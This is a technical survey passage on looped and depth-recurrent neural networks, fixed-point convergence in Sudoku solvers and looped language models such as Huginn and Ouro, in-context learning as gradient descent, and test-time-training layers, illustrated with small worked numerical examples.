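Some runs circle a fixed point without reaching it. Movahedi and colleagues' model, FPRM, counters this with damping, which shortens its steps whenever the fixed-point error stops improving. It halts once the error is small enough. FPRM solved 94.2% of Sudoku-Extreme with a single state and 7 million parameters. Movahedi and colleagues also changed the normalization and scaled the residual connections, so damping only partly explains this result. Damping doesn't move the fixed points, so it can stabilize a wrong answer as well as a right one. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad reported 91.4% on the same benchmark for a larger Attractor Model, but Movahedi and colleagues obtained only 71.4% when they tried to reproduce that result.

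*Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (Inui, Konishi and Kawahara, 2026) examined EqR runs that do not settle. A run counted as settled if its answer state changed by less than 5% at each of the last 64 steps. After 1,024 steps on Sudoku, 4.1% of runs had not settled, and in 96% of those the answer was still changing. Almost all the settled runs were right. This would explain why a low fixed-point error is a good sign that EqR's answer is right, and it suggests that wrong attractors are rare in its long Sudoku runs. On mazes, 14.7% of runs had not settled after 512 steps, and 1.5% of the settled ones were wrong.

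In one maze, the state moved around a loop while the answer alternated between right and wrong. Inui and colleagues therefore average the output scores over the whole run instead of reading only the last state. If the right digit's score alternates between 3 points above a wrong digit's score and 1 point below it, the answer from the last state keeps changing, but the average difference approaches 1 point in the right digit's favor, so averaging selects the right digit.

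Averaging alone does not make the answer right. Retraining only EqR's output layer to use averages led to a steady wrong answer in 80% of the unsettled Sudoku runs. Training the whole network this way worked much better. In versions with a slightly smaller state, about half the runs on both tasks had not settled, although this share varied widely between training runs. About 98% of those unsettled runs still gave a steady right answer, compared with about 12% for EqR models of the same size.

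### Searching across runs and within one

Restarting EqR several times and keeping the run with the lowest fixed-point error is a simple form of search. However, the researchers designed the selection step, and the fixed-point error measures convergence instead of rule violations. A program that checks each grid against the rules and the given digits could recognize the right answer with certainty.

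It is less clear whether a single run searches. Wang and colleagues compare HRM's behaviour on Sudoku to depth-first search, which tries a value, follows its consequences and returns to an earlier choice if it reaches a contradiction. Huang and colleagues traced a 32-step TRM run that looks similar in some ways. Many cells were right early, but later steps changed both right and wrong entries. One cell switched between 2 and 6, with a 3 at step 8, before the grid settled on a consistent solution.

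A depth-first search keeps track of the choices it has ruled out, but this cell returned to values it had already held. A state drawn towards competing attractors could also switch in this way, with no record of earlier attempts. The number of backtracks a conventional solver needs does not fully predict which puzzles the network solves, since the network solves some of the hardest and fails on some easier ones. The trace shows that the network can revise its answer, but not that it compares alternatives systematically.

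## Language models that loop the same layers

Unlike a Sudoku solver, which works on one puzzle with one checkable answer, a language model has to predict each next token of ordinary text. Most research on looped language models studies Huginn or Ouro, which have quite different loops.

### Huginn and Ouro

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, on about 800 billion tokens. Two ordinary layers, P, turn the text x into an embedded input e. A block of four layers, R, then runs r times, and two final layers, C, turn the last state into next-token probabilities:

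e = P(x), s(0) = random noise, s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), p = C(s(r)).

The block receives e in every loop, a technique called input injection. During training, the number of loops was random, with an average of 32, and the gradient passed through only the last eight loops. With 32 loops, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model has only eight distinct layers.

Geiping and colleagues compare this design to gradient descent, which also starts from a random guess and needs the data at every step. The comparison explains why the block needs e, but the training objective only rewarded next-token prediction and did not require the block to reach a fixed point.

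In an earlier attempt, the block learned to ignore the state it received, and the model's perplexity was the same after one loop as after 32. Such a block reaches its fixed point in one step from any starting state, so it would pass every test of convergence and path independence without refining anything.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, which loops its entire stack of layers. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers and the 2.6-billion-parameter version has 48. Ouro starts from the token embeddings and has no input injection. Zhu and colleagues began training with eight loops but reduced them to four because the loss kept spiking. Ouro makes a prediction after every loop, and training minimizes a weighted average of the losses from these predictions. The weights come from a small exit gate that learns when to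 stop looping. If Ouro's prediction is already good after two loops, this is partly because training directly optimized the prediction at that point.

### Scores with more loops

Huginn's scores on three sets of multiple-choice questions rise with the number of loops. Guessing would give 25%.

| Loops | ARC-Easy (school science) | SciQ (science) | MMLU (many subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 47.1% | 23.6% |
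| 4 | 57.2% | 84.8% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 91.5% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 93.6% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 93.5% | 31.4% |

On grade-school maths problems, Huginn solved none with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. The low score with one loop is partly because training rarely used so few loops. For a fairer comparison, Geiping and colleagues trained a model with the same number of parameters that passes through the block only once. After 180 billion training tokens, that model solved about 2% of the problems and Huginn solved 9%, though Huginn used far more computation per token.

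The smaller Ouro, with four loops, scored 78.9% on the same kind of maths problem, compared with 72.9% for Qwen3 4B, an ordinary transformer almost three times its size. On MMLU, Qwen3 4B scored higher, with 73.2% against 67.4%. In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looping did not increase the number of facts a model could store per parameter but made the model much better at combining them.

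*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports that, in models that loop four layers between one and 12 times, accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of layer applications. Each doubling therefore adds about the same gain. A separate model was trained for each number of loops, so the result doesn't show that a single model keeps improving when it runs more loops.

### Fixed points, orbits and drifts

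Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 loops and measured each state's distance from the final state. Many tokens approached a fixed point, some much faster than others. The state at the token "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette settled into an orbit. The state at the token "wrong" in another prompt drifted steadily in one direction, which Geiping and colleagues suggest could help the model count its loops. A given token produced a similar orbit, drift or fixed point from several random starting states. Huginn is therefore path independent on these tokens, by Anil and colleagues' definition.

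Those plots show only a few selected tokens. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* instead classifies every token in a test set of maths problems and finds that only 0.02% of Huginn's tokens did not reach a fixed point. The share rose to 0.14% with the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues used for their orbit plots.

The classification counts a token in Huginn as having reached a fixed point if the cosine between its state and its final state is at least 0.95 in 90% of the loops examined. A cosine of 0.95 allows an angle of 18 degrees, so a token whose state keeps moving in a small orbit would also count. Wide orbits therefore seem to be rare in Huginn, but narrow ones could be common.

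### A cycle of layers inside the loop

When a loop reaches a fixed point, the state after each of its layers also stops changing from one pass to the next. Suppose a loop applies layer A and then layer B, and has a fixed point x, so that B(A(x)) = x. Applying A to both sides gives A(B(A(x))) = A(x). The state between the two layers, A(x), is therefore a fixed point of the loop that applies B first and then A.

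For example, suppose layer A adds 3 and layer B halves the result. Starting from 9, the states after A are 12, 9, 7.5 and so on, approaching 6, while the states after B are 6, 4.5, 3.75 and so on, approaching 3. In the limit, A adds 3 and B subtracts 3 in every loop. The changes made by individual layers never shrink to zero, even though the loop as a whole converges. In a converged loop, the changes within one pass must cancel, so opposition between layers is unavoidable. Patrawala and colleagues found such opposition in ordinary transformers too.

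*A Mechanistic Analysis* finds such cycles in Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to looping. In all three, the state after each layer quickly approached its own limit. In the smaller Ouro model, the state kept drifting for all 128 loops.

Attention patterns settle along with the states. A layer has the same weights in every loop, so if its input hardly changes between loops, its attention pattern can't change much either. Over the first eight loops, each layer's attention pattern was most similar to its own pattern in other loops, even in Ouro. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads whose function changes from one loop to the next and found none in the last looped layer of eight models.

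The layers within a loop also work in stages, much like those Lad and colleagues described for ordinary transformers. In Ouro and Parcae, the spread of attention over earlier tokens changes across a single loop much as it does across all the layers of a comparable ordinary model. The converted Llama repeats only the middle stages because its unlooped layers handle the first and last. Huginn's pattern matches no known ordinary model.

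Ouro has no separate final layers, so every loop has to end in a state that the unembedding can decode. In later loops, the accuracy of logit-lens predictions falls over the early layers and then recovers. The early layers seem to turn the prediction back into features, which the later layers turn into a new prediction.

The stage view and the refinement view are therefore compatible in these models. Within each loop, the layers form stages that do different jobs, and each complete loop refines the estimate. An ordinary transformer passes through its stages only once, so it has no equivalent of the second loop.

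### Why some loops settle

*A Mechanistic Analysis* explains part of the difference between models by writing one loop as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + N(x(t), e),

where the matrix A carries over the old state, B adds the input, and N stands for everything nonlinear. Without N, the state settles only if all eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in size. The halving system has A = 0.5, and the counter has A = 1. A plain residual loop without input injection also has A = 1 in every direction, while in the converted Llama the largest eigenvalue is 0.48.

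To test this, the researchers trained small versions of Parcae with at most 16 loops, setting A to a single number they chose. With A = 1, the state kept growing in longer runs and perplexity rose. With A = 0.25, the state and perplexity stayed stable, and the stages remained the same through 128 loops. The nonlinear part matters too, since untrained networks with Ouro's type of normalization were unstable even with input injection.

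The training method can also determine whether a loop settles. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang and colleagues trained models of Huginn's design with exactly five loops. When the gradient passed through all five, running 64 loops raised perplexity by more than 25%. When it passed through only the last two, perplexity rose by at most 2%. Progressive training in the maze networks similarly kept the earlier steps out of the weight update.

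### Tokens that settle at different depths

Huang and colleagues count a token as converged once its state changes by less than 2% in every remaining loop. In Huginn, the number of loops a token took to converge was almost unrelated to its position in the text (rank correlation 0.14), and later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones. This can happen even though each token reads the earlier ones through attention, because a token may depend on only a few of them and the 2% threshold allows for small changes in the rest.

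In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) measured how the predictions of a small model converged across loops. The model was trained from scratch with an average of eight loops. A token counted as still changing if the KL divergence between its predictions in successive loops was above 0.001. About 33% of tokens were still changing at loop 7, 10% at loop 8 and 0.1% at loop 16. Whitespace converged earliest and content words latest.

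The model's loss fell from 3.80 after one loop to 3.20 after eight, then stayed there through 32 loops. Logan tried ending the loops for each token as soon as its prediction stabilized. This gave the same loss as running eight loops for every token but needed only 4.94 loops per token on average. A classifier trained to predict when to stop saved almost no loops.

A smaller model that Logan trained with an average of four loops stopped improving after about four. The two models also differed in size and training text, but the result suggests that training largely determines how many loops a model runs before it stops improving. If so, a model may settle after eight loops even when the problem does not require eight steps.

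### Whether another loop improves the prediction

Olszowiec and colleagues compared predictions after every loop in eight models. They measured accuracy on next-token prediction in the text of maths problems, where the right answer is known. They counted a token's state as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as long as its first ones, which is a much weaker condition than reaching a fixed point. LoopUS and Rec-OLMo are ordinary models that other researchers had converted to looping.

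| Model | Tokens that settle | Next-token accuracy over the loops |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 98–100% | Rises from 45% to 62%, mostly by loop 10 of 16 |
| Parcae and Rec-OLMo | 98–100% | Gains 2 to 4 points, then stays flat |
| LoopUS | 98–100% | Rises from 24% to 42% in the second loop, then stays flat |
| Ouro 2.6B | 93–96% | Best at loop 4, then falls |
| Ouro 1.4B | 10–19% | Best at loop 3 or 4, then falls |

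Shrinking steps don't guarantee better predictions. The larger Ouro model's states mostly settle by this measure, but its accuracy still falls when it runs more than the four loops used in training.

Two other versions of Ouro, fine-tuned to write out their reasoning, usually predicted the text best after one or two loops. After the last loop, their loss was 5% and 22% higher than after the first. The test measured how well they predicted the wording of a problem, not how well they solved it, so it does not show that extra loops harm their reasoning.

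When the models wrote their own answers, most tokens needed little refinement. In six of the eight models, the top choice after the first loop was already the final one for 76% to 89% of tokens, and later loops mainly changed the probabilities. In Huginn, this was true of only a third of tokens, and it took 8 to 11 loops to reach 90%. The top choice did not change noticeably more often on harder maths problems. These are averages over all the tokens in an answer, so a few difficult tokens could still depend on the later loops.

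Olszowiec and colleagues also added noise to the starting state at the last token of the prompt. Noise four times as large as the state made Ouro and LoopUS produce broken or unrelated text. Models with input injection gave fluent answers about as often as before, even with noise 50 times as large, although the wording often changed. For these models, adding noise is much like choosing another random start, because the original state is already noise and the prompt remains available in every loop. Ouro and LoopUS have no second copy of the prompt to recover from. Replacing the state halfway through a run, as Bansal and colleagues did with mazes, would be a stricter test of recovery.

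### Orbits as computation or leftovers

Geiping and colleagues suggest that Huginn's orbits might help with arithmetic, but they did not test this by removing an orbit. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* reports such an experiment on two Sudoku solvers, HRM and FPRM.

Near a solution, one oscillating part of the state can fade more slowly than the rest and keep the rest moving. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, u and v, which both start at 1 and follow

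u(t+1) = −0.9 u(t), v(t+1) = 0.5 v(t) + u(t).

After 20 steps, v is still about 0.09 in size and changes sign at every step, whereas without u it would have shrunk to about a millionth of its starting value. If the factor were −1 instead of −0.9, the oscillation would never end.

The researchers removed the slow oscillation once, when the solver was already close to a solution, and then let the solver continue normally. The state settled sooner and the answer stayed the same, so the oscillation was no longer needed at that point. When they kept suppressing it in FPRM before the answer had stabilized, performance fell. Early oscillations may therefore help find the answer, although repeated interference could also have disrupted the solver in other ways.

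They also designed a solver, QRR, whose answer does not depend on certain rotations of its state. QRR can therefore stop while the state is still rotating, and on Sudoku it stopped after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM. These results show that a state can keep moving after the useful computation has finished, but this has not been tested for Huginn's orbits.

### Settling on a wrong answer

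Scores can also keep changing after a model has settled on an answer. If the scores of two candidates go from 5 and 3 to 8 and 6, the first still leads by 2. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, found that shifts shared by all candidates made up about 45% of the total size of Huginn's score changes between loops, by their measure.

They then compared Huginn's answers at earlier loops with its answers at loop 32, on 128 MMLU questions:

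| Compared with loop 32 | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong | Same right answer | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop 4 | 24 | 7 | 30 | 20 | 47 |
| Loop 8 | 18 | 12 | 26 | 26 | 46 |
| Loop 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 40 | 68 |
| Loop 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 43 | 77 |

Between loops 4 and 32, Huginn changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but the most common change was from one wrong answer to another. By loop 16, it had reached its final answer on 108 questions, and 68 of those answers were wrong. Huginn is weak on this test, with 44 right answers at the end, so a stronger model would settle on fewer wrong answers. On 128 harder science questions, it did no better than guessing, so its answer changes there are hard to interpret.

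Restarting from other random states helped the Sudoku solvers but would probably help Huginn less. If Huginn's long-run behaviour depends as little on its starting state as Geiping and colleagues' plots suggest, most restarts would produce the same wrong answer.

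## Sequence layers built to run an optimizer

Geiping and colleagues compared Huginn's loop to gradient descent, but nobody has identified a loss that the loop descends. For some other networks, researchers can write down such a loss, which measures how well a small model represented in the network's state fits the data in the prompt. The procedure that lowers this loss during a forward pass is called the inner loop, and the ordinary training that sets the network's weights is called the outer loop.

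An inner loop can run through the layers, with each layer taking one more step on the same data, or along the tokens, with each new token causing a step inside a single layer. Researchers found the first kind in small transformers trained on simple tasks, while the second kind comes from layers built that way on purpose.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows how attention could do this. It uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so each token adds up the values of other tokens weighted by the dot products between its query and their keys. The paper gives weights that make one such layer perform exactly one step of gradient descent on a regression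 problem.

Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for the output at x = 3. The model to fit is y = wx, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors:

L(w) = ½(w − 2)² + ½(2w − 4)² = 2.5(w − 2)².

The gradient is 5(w − 2), so a step of size 0.1 takes w to w − 0.5(w − 2). Starting from 0, w goes to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and its distance to 2 halves at every layer. This is the halving system again, except that the examples now determine the value it converges to.

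No token stores w. Each layer instead subtracts from every example the part that the latest step explains. To the second number of a token with input x, it adds −0.1 times the sum of yᵢxᵢx over the examples:

| After layer | Implied w | First example | Second example | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) |
| 2 | 1.5 | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) |
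| 3 | 1.75 | (1, 0.25) | (2, 0.5) | (3, −5.25) |

Flipping the sign of the query's second number gives the predictions 3, 4.5 and 5.25, which approach the correct answer of 6.

The construction recovers from fewer disturbances than an ordinary gradient descent program. If someone overwrites w in the ordinary program, the next steps correct it, because the examples are stored separately. In the transformer, the examples are part of the state that the layers change. Adding 1 to the query's second number shifts every later value by 1, as in the counter. Changing what remains of the first example after layer 1 from 1 to 2 moves the final w from 2 to 2.2. The later layers correct a disturbance only if it changes all the tokens consistently, as a different w would have done.

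### What trained transformers do

To see whether training finds this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on random regression problems with ten examples each. The trained layers had the same loss as one gradient step with the best step size and made almost identical predictions to it.

Different methods can reach the same loss, so they also compared the weights. After they corrected for differences in scale, the average of the trained and constructed weights worked as well as either. The trained layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent when the inputs were larger than in training. Doubling every number in the examples above shows why gradient descent fails. The gradient becomes 20(w − 2), and a step of 0.1 makes w alternate between 0 and 4 forever. An exact regression method would not fail this way, so the failure is good evidence that the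 trained layer uses gradient descent.

Models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent. When the inputs have several dimensions, the loss can be much steeper in some directions than in others, and a step small enough for the steep directions makes little progress in the shallow ones. The trained models matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each layer to even out the slopes. For models with five layers and separate weights, matching them required tuning a step size and a transformation strength for every layer. Averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer preserved the loss, so the evidence is weaker for deeper models.

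*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, on linear regression data, the best possible single layer of linear attention performs one gradient step. Any successful training run must therefore learn to do this.

These models were explicitly trained to learn from examples. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, asked whether predicting the next item in a sequence is enough. "Mesa-optimizer" is Hubinger and colleagues' term for an optimizer that training produces inside a network. In the simplest sequences, each item s is the previous one multiplied by a matrix, which differs from sequence to sequence. A good predictor has to estimate that matrix from the items so far, for example by choosing Φ to minimize

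½ Σ ‖s(i+1) − Φ s(i)‖².

Single linear attention layers again learned to perform one gradient step on this loss almost exactly. In standard transformers with softmax and MLP layers, the first layer copied the previous item into each position, which created the pairs that the regression needed. The next item became easier to decode in later layers. With three or seven layers, the prediction error fell with sequence length almost exactly as it did for the same number of steps of an improved gradient method. The researchers had tuned that method for accuracy, not to imitate the transformers.

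Easier decoding at later layers is weak evidence for an optimizer, since the tuned lens shows something similar in ordinary language models. A mistake that such an optimizer would make is stronger evidence. When the researchers gave the trained models a list of separate regression examples, the copying step paired each input with its answer, but it also paired each answer with the next, unrelated input. The theory predicts that these false pairs will distort the fit. The models' loss rose briefly before it fell, and so did the loss of a least-squares program given the same true and false pairs.

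### Where the account fails

In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved that a single linear attention layer trained on such sequences learns to perform gradient descent if its weights start in a suitable diagonal form and the first item satisfies certain conditions. A first item with independent, normally distributed entries satisfies them. Without such conditions, the trained layer generally does not perform plain gradient descent.

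Even when it does, one step may not be enough to predict the next item. Suppose every item is a single number and each is −1 times the previous one. A gradient step from zero estimates this multiplier as a fixed step size times the average product of neighbouring items. That average is −1 for the sequence 1, −1, 1 and −4 for the sequence 2, −2, 2, so a step size of 1 gives the right multiplier for the first sequence but −4 for the second. Zheng and colleagues show that the learned optimizer fails in this way when the first item comes from a standard normal distribution.

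The experiments used small transformers and synthetic data, so they also don't establish how large language models learn from prompts. The 2022 paper describes its explanation as likely to cover only a limited part of the process. Zheng and colleagues cite later work suggesting that attention models with several layers can run faster methods, such as Newton's method.

### Fast weights and the delta rule

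The second direction, along the tokens, has a longer history. In *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992), Schmidhuber proposed a pair of networks in which the first learns to change the weights of the second while they process a sequence. These rapidly changing weights, called fast weights, serve as memory, while the trained weights of the first network stay fixed during the sequence.

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that linear attention is a system of this kind. If each token supplies a key k and a value v, one can store them by adding their outer product to a matrix W:

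W ← W + v kᵀ.

Applying W to a query q then gives the sum of the stored values, each multiplied by k·q, which is what linear attention computes. W stays the same size however long the text is, whereas ordinary attention has to keep every earlier key and value.

Adding new entries never removes old ones. If a document first associates a key of length 1 with the value 2 and later with the value 5, the memory returns 7. Schlag and colleagues therefore used the delta rule, which dates from 1960 and follows from gradient descent on the squared error of the current token. The loss and its gradient are

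ℓ(W) = ½‖Wk − v‖² and ∇ℓ = (Wk − v)kᵀ,

so a step of size η gives

W ← W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ.

The update writes only the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns. For a key of length 1 and η = 0.5, each repetition halves the error, so if the stored value is 2 and the new value is 5, the memory returns 3.5, then 4.25, and gets closer to 5 with each repetition. Additive writing is also a gradient step, but on the loss −v·Wk, which falls as the output agrees more with the value. That loss has no minimum, because a larger W can always lower it further.

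The difference shows when the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) arrive one at a time and then repeat. The table gives w after each pass through both examples, with a step size of 0.1. The last column shows the exact solution for all the examples so far, with a penalty of 0.05w² on large weights.

| Passes | Additive writing | Delta rule | Exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.42 | 1.98 |
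| 3 | 3 | 1.69 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.83 | 1.99 |

Like the counter, additive writing overshoots the right answer on the second pass and keeps going, whereas the delta rule converges. Adding 100 to w shifts the result of additive writing by 100 permanently, but the delta rule reduces the extra 100 to 54 after one more pass and 29 after two. This recovery depends on the text, because the memory corrects an entry only when later tokens have similar keys.

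### Test-time training and MesaNet

Test-time training (TTT) layers replace the single matrix with a small model that keeps learning as the network processes the sequence. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun et al., 2024) describes TTT-Linear, whose inner model is one matrix, and TTT-MLP, whose inner model is a two-layer network. For each token, the layer takes a gradient step that trains the inner model to map the key to a target based on the value, then applies the updated model to the query. The outer loop learns the inner model's starting weights and how the step size should depend on the token. Titans, a related design, adds momentum, so each update also carries over part of the earlier ones.

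All these layers take only one or a few steps per update. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, instead solve the inner problem almost exactly at every token. Their layer keeps two running totals, G = Σ v kᵀ and H = Σ k kᵀ, in which older tokens gradually count for less. The matrix that minimizes the total squared error, plus a penalty Λ on large weights, gives the output

G(H + Λ)⁻¹q.

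In the example above, G is 10 and H is 5 after one pass, so with Λ = 0.1 the solution is 10/5.1, or 1.96. For larger matrices, MesaNet finds (H + Λ)⁻¹q with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver for linear equations. The main models used 30 solver steps. Stopping once the error was small enough gave the same performance with about nine steps on average.

The researchers compared the three kinds of update in language models with a billion parameters, letting old entries fade in all three. On held-out text, perplexity was 10.99 with additive writes, 10.89 with the delta rule and 10.83 with MesaNet. On tasks that require recalling information from the prompt, the scores were 39.6%, 39.5% and 41.8%, in the same order. An ordinary transformer, which keeps all its earlier keys and values, scored 52.3%. With 30 solver steps, a MesaNet layer does roughly 30 times as much arithmetic as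 a linear attention layer.

Forgetting old tokens lowered perplexity far more than solving the problem exactly. An earlier version of the layer, from the 2023 work on mesa-optimization, also computed the optimum but could not be trained to forget, so its inner loss gave too much weight to old tokens. Its perplexity was about 23% higher than MesaNet's at 400 million parameters. Moving from additive writes to MesaNet improved perplexity by only about 1.5%.

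### Training with the inner loop reversed

*Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein and colleagues, 2026) reports that fitting keys to values more closely in the inner loop does not improve results, and that deliberately making the fit worse does not harm them. This is evidence against the view that the inner loop works by fitting keys to values. The experiments used LaCT, a TTT design for language and for rendering scenes from new viewpoints, and ViTTT, a version for classifying images.

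Taking more inner steps at test time lowered LaCT's inner loss but made both its text predictions and its rendered images worse. Liu and colleagues then retrained the models from scratch with gradient ascent, so that every inner step moved away from the supposed target. In a separate experiment, they used the key in place of the query when reading the memory. Neither change did much harm:

| Version | LaCT text perplexity (lower is better) | LaCT image quality (higher is better) | ViTTT accuracy |
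|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key used as query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

They also found that queries and keys have quite different distributions, although a memory trained on keys should work best on queries that resemble the keys. They conclude that these layers do not store and retrieve associations, and offer a theorem to explain what the layers do instead.

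The theorem covers any inner model whose last layer is linear and has no bias. With vectors written as rows, such a model is f(x) = φ(x)W, where φ stands for all its earlier layers. A gradient step on a loss L for the key k changes W by

φ(k)ᵀg, where g = −η ∂L/∂f(k).

After the step, the output for a query q is therefore

φ′(q)(W + φ(k)ᵀg),

where φ′ is the updated version of φ. This has the form of linear attention, with φ′(q) as the query, φ(k) as the key and g as the value. Changing descent to ascent only reverses the sign of g, and the outer loop can learn weights that reverse it back.

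Liu and colleagues also simplified LaCT step by step until only standard linear attention remained. Linear attention had a perplexity of 16.80, compared with 16.43 for the full design. The best version, at 15.93, updated only the last layer of the inner model. Many of the components that designers had added to improve memorization were therefore unnecessary. Several of the simplified versions can also process all tokens in parallel, which made the layer up to four times as fast.

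### What the reversal leaves open

An update can have the form the theorem describes and still fit the memory to its target. For squared error, g is η(v − f(k)), the step size times the memory's current error. The delta rule therefore satisfies the theorem, and it moves the stored value towards its target. The 2022 construction showed that linear attention can perform a gradient step, and Liu and colleagues show that a gradient step can be written as linear attention. Whether such a layer optimizes therefore depends partly on how optimization is defined.

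LaCT's use of orthogonalization also doesn't fit the theorem as neatly as the paper suggests. LaCT orthogonalizes each accumulated update, which makes it equally strong in all the directions it affects. The derivation instead orthogonalizes each token's contribution separately and then adds the results, which can give a different answer. For a single number, orthogonalizing means keeping only the sign. The sign of 3 − 1 is 1, while the signs of 3 and −1 add up to 0. Removing orthogonalization raised the language model's perplexity from 15.97 to 16.80, the largest effect of any simplification on that model.

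Liu and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the harm from extra inner steps. The rest of the network learned to work with a certain number of steps, so changing that number at test time creates a mismatch. Retraining with more steps would show whether a better fit is itself harmful. MesaNet largely avoids the mismatch because further steps hardly change the output once its solver has converged.

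*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (Hu, 2026) responds to the gradient-ascent result. LaCT and ViTTT use the loss −v·f(k), which rewards agreement between v and f(k). For this loss, ascent and descent are equivalent once the network reverses the signs of the last layer's starting weights and output. A memory trained with ascent can store −5 wherever one trained with descent stores 5, and the next layer can flip the sign. We would therefore expect equal scores even if both models rely on memory.

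This equivalence does not hold for squared error. With a key of length 1 and a step size of 0.5, descent multiplies the error by 0.5 at each repetition, while ascent multiplies it by 1.5. Hu trained a small classifier with squared error three times in each direction, and it reached 79.5% accuracy with descent and 70.4% with ascent. The surrounding weights could only partly adapt to ascent.

Hu also intervened on trained TTT-Linear models, which use squared error, without retraining them. The table gives their perplexity on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*:

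| Change to the inner update | 760 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Current prediction left out | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| No updates at all | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Sign reversed | 2,596 | 1,530 |

The large effect of reversing the sign shows that the surrounding weights depend closely on the direction of the update. It doesn't contradict the retraining result, because these weights had no chance to adapt. The second and third rows are more informative about how the memory works. The models depend heavily on their fast weights, but leaving out the prediction, which distinguishes the delta rule from additive writing, raised perplexity by only about 3%.

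That figure may understate the role of error correction. TTT-Linear normalizes the memory's output before computing the loss, so the rest of the update still depends on what the memory contains. The test also used only one novel, which the models may have seen in training, and did not check whether they could replace an outdated fact. But the inner steps are small. Even in the layer with the largest typical steps, the plain delta rule would need about 16 repetitions of a key to halve its error. Normalization changes the exact number, but few associations in a text recur that often.

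In *Modular TTT*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many variants under the same conditions and came to a similar conclusion. Squared error and the agreement loss performed about equally well, and deeper inner models tended to do worse. Weight decay, which shrinks the fast weights at every update, helped. Decay also lets additive writing settle. If w halves before each addition of 1, it approaches 2 instead of growing forever. This may be one reason explicit error correction adds so little.

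### Inner losses closer to the task

Liu and colleagues limited their analysis to layers that associate keys with values. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon et al., 2025) uses the language model's own next-token loss, the quantity the model is supposed to minimize, as the inner loss. This is possible because the correct next token appears in the text one step later, whereas an image classifier never receives the label of a test image. The outer loop trains the starting weights so that predictions are good after the inner updates, and the inner loss falls as the model reads more context. In this version, many steps have to run one after another, and the gradient from a single token is occasionally large enough to make training unstable.

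*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) uses a substitute that needs less computation. Its fast weights learn to predict a transformed version of the model's hidden state at the next token. The method updates them with additive writes during training, but at test time it solves a regression over the prompt once, before the model answers. This improved four existing language models by 2.9 to 4.1 points on RULER, a set of long-context tests. With the same data, computation and update rule, targets that combined several neighbouring positions scored at least five points lower at every text length. The choice of inner target therefore matters in this design, even though reversing the inner loss did not matter in LaCT.

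*Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) combines the two directions by sharing the same fast weights among several layers, so the memory changes both from token to token and from layer to layer. This improved both language modelling and the rendering of new viewpoints, with the same amount of memory or less. The trained models also depended on the connections between layers that the shared memory provides.

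## What a fixed number of layers can and cannot reach

MesaNet's solver can stop once its error is small, but an ordinary transformer stops after its last layer whether or not its result has converged. This limits refinement in three ways. The network's behavior with more layers is undefined, a slow method may not converge before the last layer, and some problems may need more consecutive steps than the network has layers, whatever the method.

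### Convergence without a repeated update

A sequence converges if its terms eventually come as close as we like to some limit and stay there. This definition applies to infinite sequences, but a network with 32 different layers produces only 32 terms. Whether it converges therefore depends on what we assume further layers would do.

The same network can be extended with more layers in ways that lead to different outcomes. Suppose a network has three layers that act on a single number. The first two each halve the distance to 1, and the last subtracts 1, so an input of 9 becomes 5, then 3, then 2. If we keep repeating the last layer, the state goes to 1, 0, −1 and keeps falling without end. If we repeat the whole stack, each pass takes x to (x − 1)/4, so the state goes from 2 to 0.25, then about −0.19, and approaches −1/3. If we append more halving layers instead, the state approaches 1.

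When Jastrzębski and colleagues repeated the last block of ResNet-110, the state exploded until they scaled the block's output down.

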